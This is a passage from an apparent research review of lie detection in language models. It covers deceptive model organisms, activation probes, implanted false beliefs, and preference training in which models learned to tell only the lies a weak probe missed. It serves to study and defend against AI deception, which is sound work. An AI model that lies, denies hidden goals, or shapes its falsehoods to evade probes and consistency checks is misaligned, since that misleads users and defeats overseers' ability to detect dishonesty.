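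This weakens the earlier results somewhat. Vaugrante and colleagues confirmed that each model knew the right answer under ordinary conditions, which makes it likely that the model disbelieved its false answer but doesn't establish what it represented while giving it. Hofstätter and colleagues had better evidence in the potassium example, where the model's answer changed with the passage but contradicted it, though they describe such cases as anecdotal. When a model gave the same false answer whatever the passage said, their method could not identify its belief.

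Researchers can confirm a hidden belief only if it shows somewhere, and Cooney and colleagues looked for it in the models' written reasoning. This biased the test, because it would have excluded any model that lied without mentioning the truth in its reasoning. A judge model that read the reasoning reached a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on these organisms, well above the other detectors, partly because the researchers had selected lies that the reasoning revealed.

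### Probes of internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, so it doesn't depend on contradictions in the model's answers. Cooney and colleagues trained one on the activations as a model answers yes or no to "did you lie?". The training examples included models that confessed to a lie and models that denied it. The probe's median balanced accuracy was 0.81 on prompted lies but 0.65 on the trained organisms. It reached 0.85 when prompts alone produced the same denials about gender, so the drop was probably caused by the organisms' training rather than the subject of the lie.

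A larger training set appears to help. For *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) collected 163,016 transcripts, most of them ending with a follow-up such as "Did you answer accurately?". The transcripts pair both honest and false first answers with both honest and false replies to the follow-up, so the probe has to recognize a lie about an earlier lie. To score a new case, the researchers supply the replies "yes" and "no" in turn and compare the probe's readings.

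Hollinsworth and colleagues tested the probes on seven kinds of model organism from Cooney and colleagues and one of their own, asking each about hidden goals it had and goals it lacked. The AUC was between 90.4% and 99.7% for five of the eight, 81% and 83% for the two that assumed a gender, and 63% for the one that underperformed at mathematics. The probe by Cooney and colleagues had a median AUC of 75%. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies that a monitor could recognize from the written reasoning, although the probe was not given that reasoning.

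A much simpler measure, the model's relative probability of admitting or denying the lie, did about as well as one of the most elaborate probes, with a median AUC of 91.3% against 90.8%. The output probabilities therefore contain some of the evidence of a lie, even when the model flatly denies it.

In these tests, the same denial could be honest from one model organism and a lie from another, so a detector that saw only the text could not tell them apart. A consistent false story would not by itself defeat a probe, as long as the model still represents the story as false when it answers.

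That condition can fail within a single model. Hollinsworth and colleagues trained their own model organism to steer enterprise customers towards a fictional cloud provider and deny doing so, but to behave normally with free users. The probe separated true from false denials with an AUC of 99.7% for enterprise customers. For free users, it flagged only 2% of the model's denials of the same goal. The model may not have represented itself as having the goal in that context, so its denials may not have been lies.

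### False facts implanted by training on documents

False beliefs, as well as lies, provide evidence about how coherent a falsehood can become. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained models to believe false facts, such as that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. For each fact, they wrote a description of a world in which it was true, then generated 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. They fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on these documents together with ordinary web pages.

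The models applied the false facts well beyond the training documents. A model trained on the false claim that cakes should be baked at 450°F used it when writing software for an oven and when estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. Models also kept most of the 24 false beliefs through a four-turn debate in which another model pointed out contradictions. Letting a Qwen model reason for longer, up to about 1,200 tokens, did not consistently weaken its false beliefs. In one case, its reasoning included the common advice of 350°F, but it still chose 450°F.

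The exceptions were claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but called it false when asked to criticize a text that stated it. This inconsistency between tasks resembles the green bananas example.

When given the false fact in its prompt instead, the model used it in related tasks but often abandoned it when challenged. It behaved like a liar that still has the truth available, whereas the document-trained model behaved more as if it sincerely believed the false fact.

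In a stricter test for any remaining internal difference, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in a smaller Llama model and trained linear probes to tell true statements from false ones across many subjects. The probes detected most of the implanted falsehoods, but they could not distinguish real knowledge from any of the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended, or from three of the five dated before then.

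So a model can acquire a false picture that passes many checks, much as Deductive Closure Training spread changed facts to their implications. However, much of the consistency came from the researchers, who worked out the consequences in advance. If gravity follows a different law in their description, for example, they have to decide whether the length of a year changes. A model that improvises a lie has no such description to draw on. Once a model believes the false picture, repeating it is no longer a lie. Consistency training could in principle turn an existing lie into a belief in the same way. The statement would still be false, but a detector would have no contradiction or contrary belief to find.

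Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to get this effect without a separate training run for each fact. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts, each document preceded by a marked field stating its fact. They then put new false facts in that field. On simple questions, the model used the new fact without citing the prompt in 9% of answers before training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000.

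When the user asked "Are you sure?" and then insisted that authoritative references stated the opposite, the model kept to the false fact less often than models with ordinary implanted facts, which were trained separately on each fact.

Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for using the false fact in its prompt without mentioning its source. This made the model firmer when challenged, but slightly worse on questions that assumed the truth, such as one about ferries from New York's Atlantic coast when the prompt had placed the city in the Himalayas. They warn that the reward may have taught the model to stop citing the prompt without changing how deeply it believed the fact. The model's activations showed little sign that it registered the fact as false, before or after this last stage.

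### Training with a lie detector

Consistency training rewards a model for avoiding a visible sign of lying. Cundy and Gleave (2025) examined the effect of such pressure more closely in *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, using a probe instead of consistency checks. They built 65,000 examples in which a model could answer a question truthfully or contradict information it had been given. In training, they scored a truthful answer at 1, a lie that the probe caught at −1 and a lie that it missed at 2.

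If the probe catches a share *t* of lies, an average lie earns

$$2(1-t)-t = 2-3t,$$

which is better than the truth only if *t* is below one third. Yet when models could try out their own answers during reinforcement learning, more than 85% of their final answers were deceptive once the probe caught less than about 70% to 75% of lies. They had learned to tell the particular lies that the probe missed. With a probe that caught 95%, only 8% of the answers were lies.

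Models also stayed more honest when they were trained on fixed pairs of answers instead of their own attempts, which held deception below 25% at realistic levels of probe accuracy. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original, mostly honest model helped too. With a probe that caught about 70% of lies, a weak penalty produced around 90% undetected lies, and a strong one brought deception close to zero. Cundy and Gleave used small models, with at most 8 billion parameters, and are unsure whether the same settings would work for much larger ones.

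Models did not always evade the probe completely. One model lied in 93% of its answers, and almost all its answers scored below the probe's cut-off, but many scored much higher than truthful ones. A lower cut-off could have caught these lies, but with more false alarms.

A penalty for contradictions also works as an imperfect lie detector, so its effect may depend on similar conditions, although nobody has shown this. If a liar fails each of ten independent checks 30% of the time, at least one contradiction appears in 97% of cases. But an honest model that fails 8% of the checks by mistake would also be penalized in 57% of cases. Cundy and Gleave's scheme never penalized a truthful answer, because a careful reviewer looked at everything the probe flagged. Consistency training usually has no such reviewer, so it would push both honest and lying models towards whatever answers pass.

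### The missing experiment

No published experiment seems to have applied consistency training to models with verified lies and then measured whether those lies became more consistent. Africa and Mani come closest, but they did not check whether the false answers agreed with one another. Vaugrante and colleagues measured agreement, but only in prompted models, and left models fine-tuned for deception to later work.

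Researchers could make a first attempt using the model organisms that Cooney and colleagues released, along with the questions for each. For the gender organisms, 78 questions concern the hidden assumption, which the models deny, and 80 concern matters such as the user's age, on which they should answer honestly. Researchers could expand both sets into consistency checks and measure how often the same model violates them when lying and when answering honestly, before and after training. With 78 independent checks on the lie each time, a fall in the violation rate when lying from 30% to 14.5% would be about 2.4 times its standard error, which is large enough to detect, but a fall of five points would be too small to distinguish from chance.
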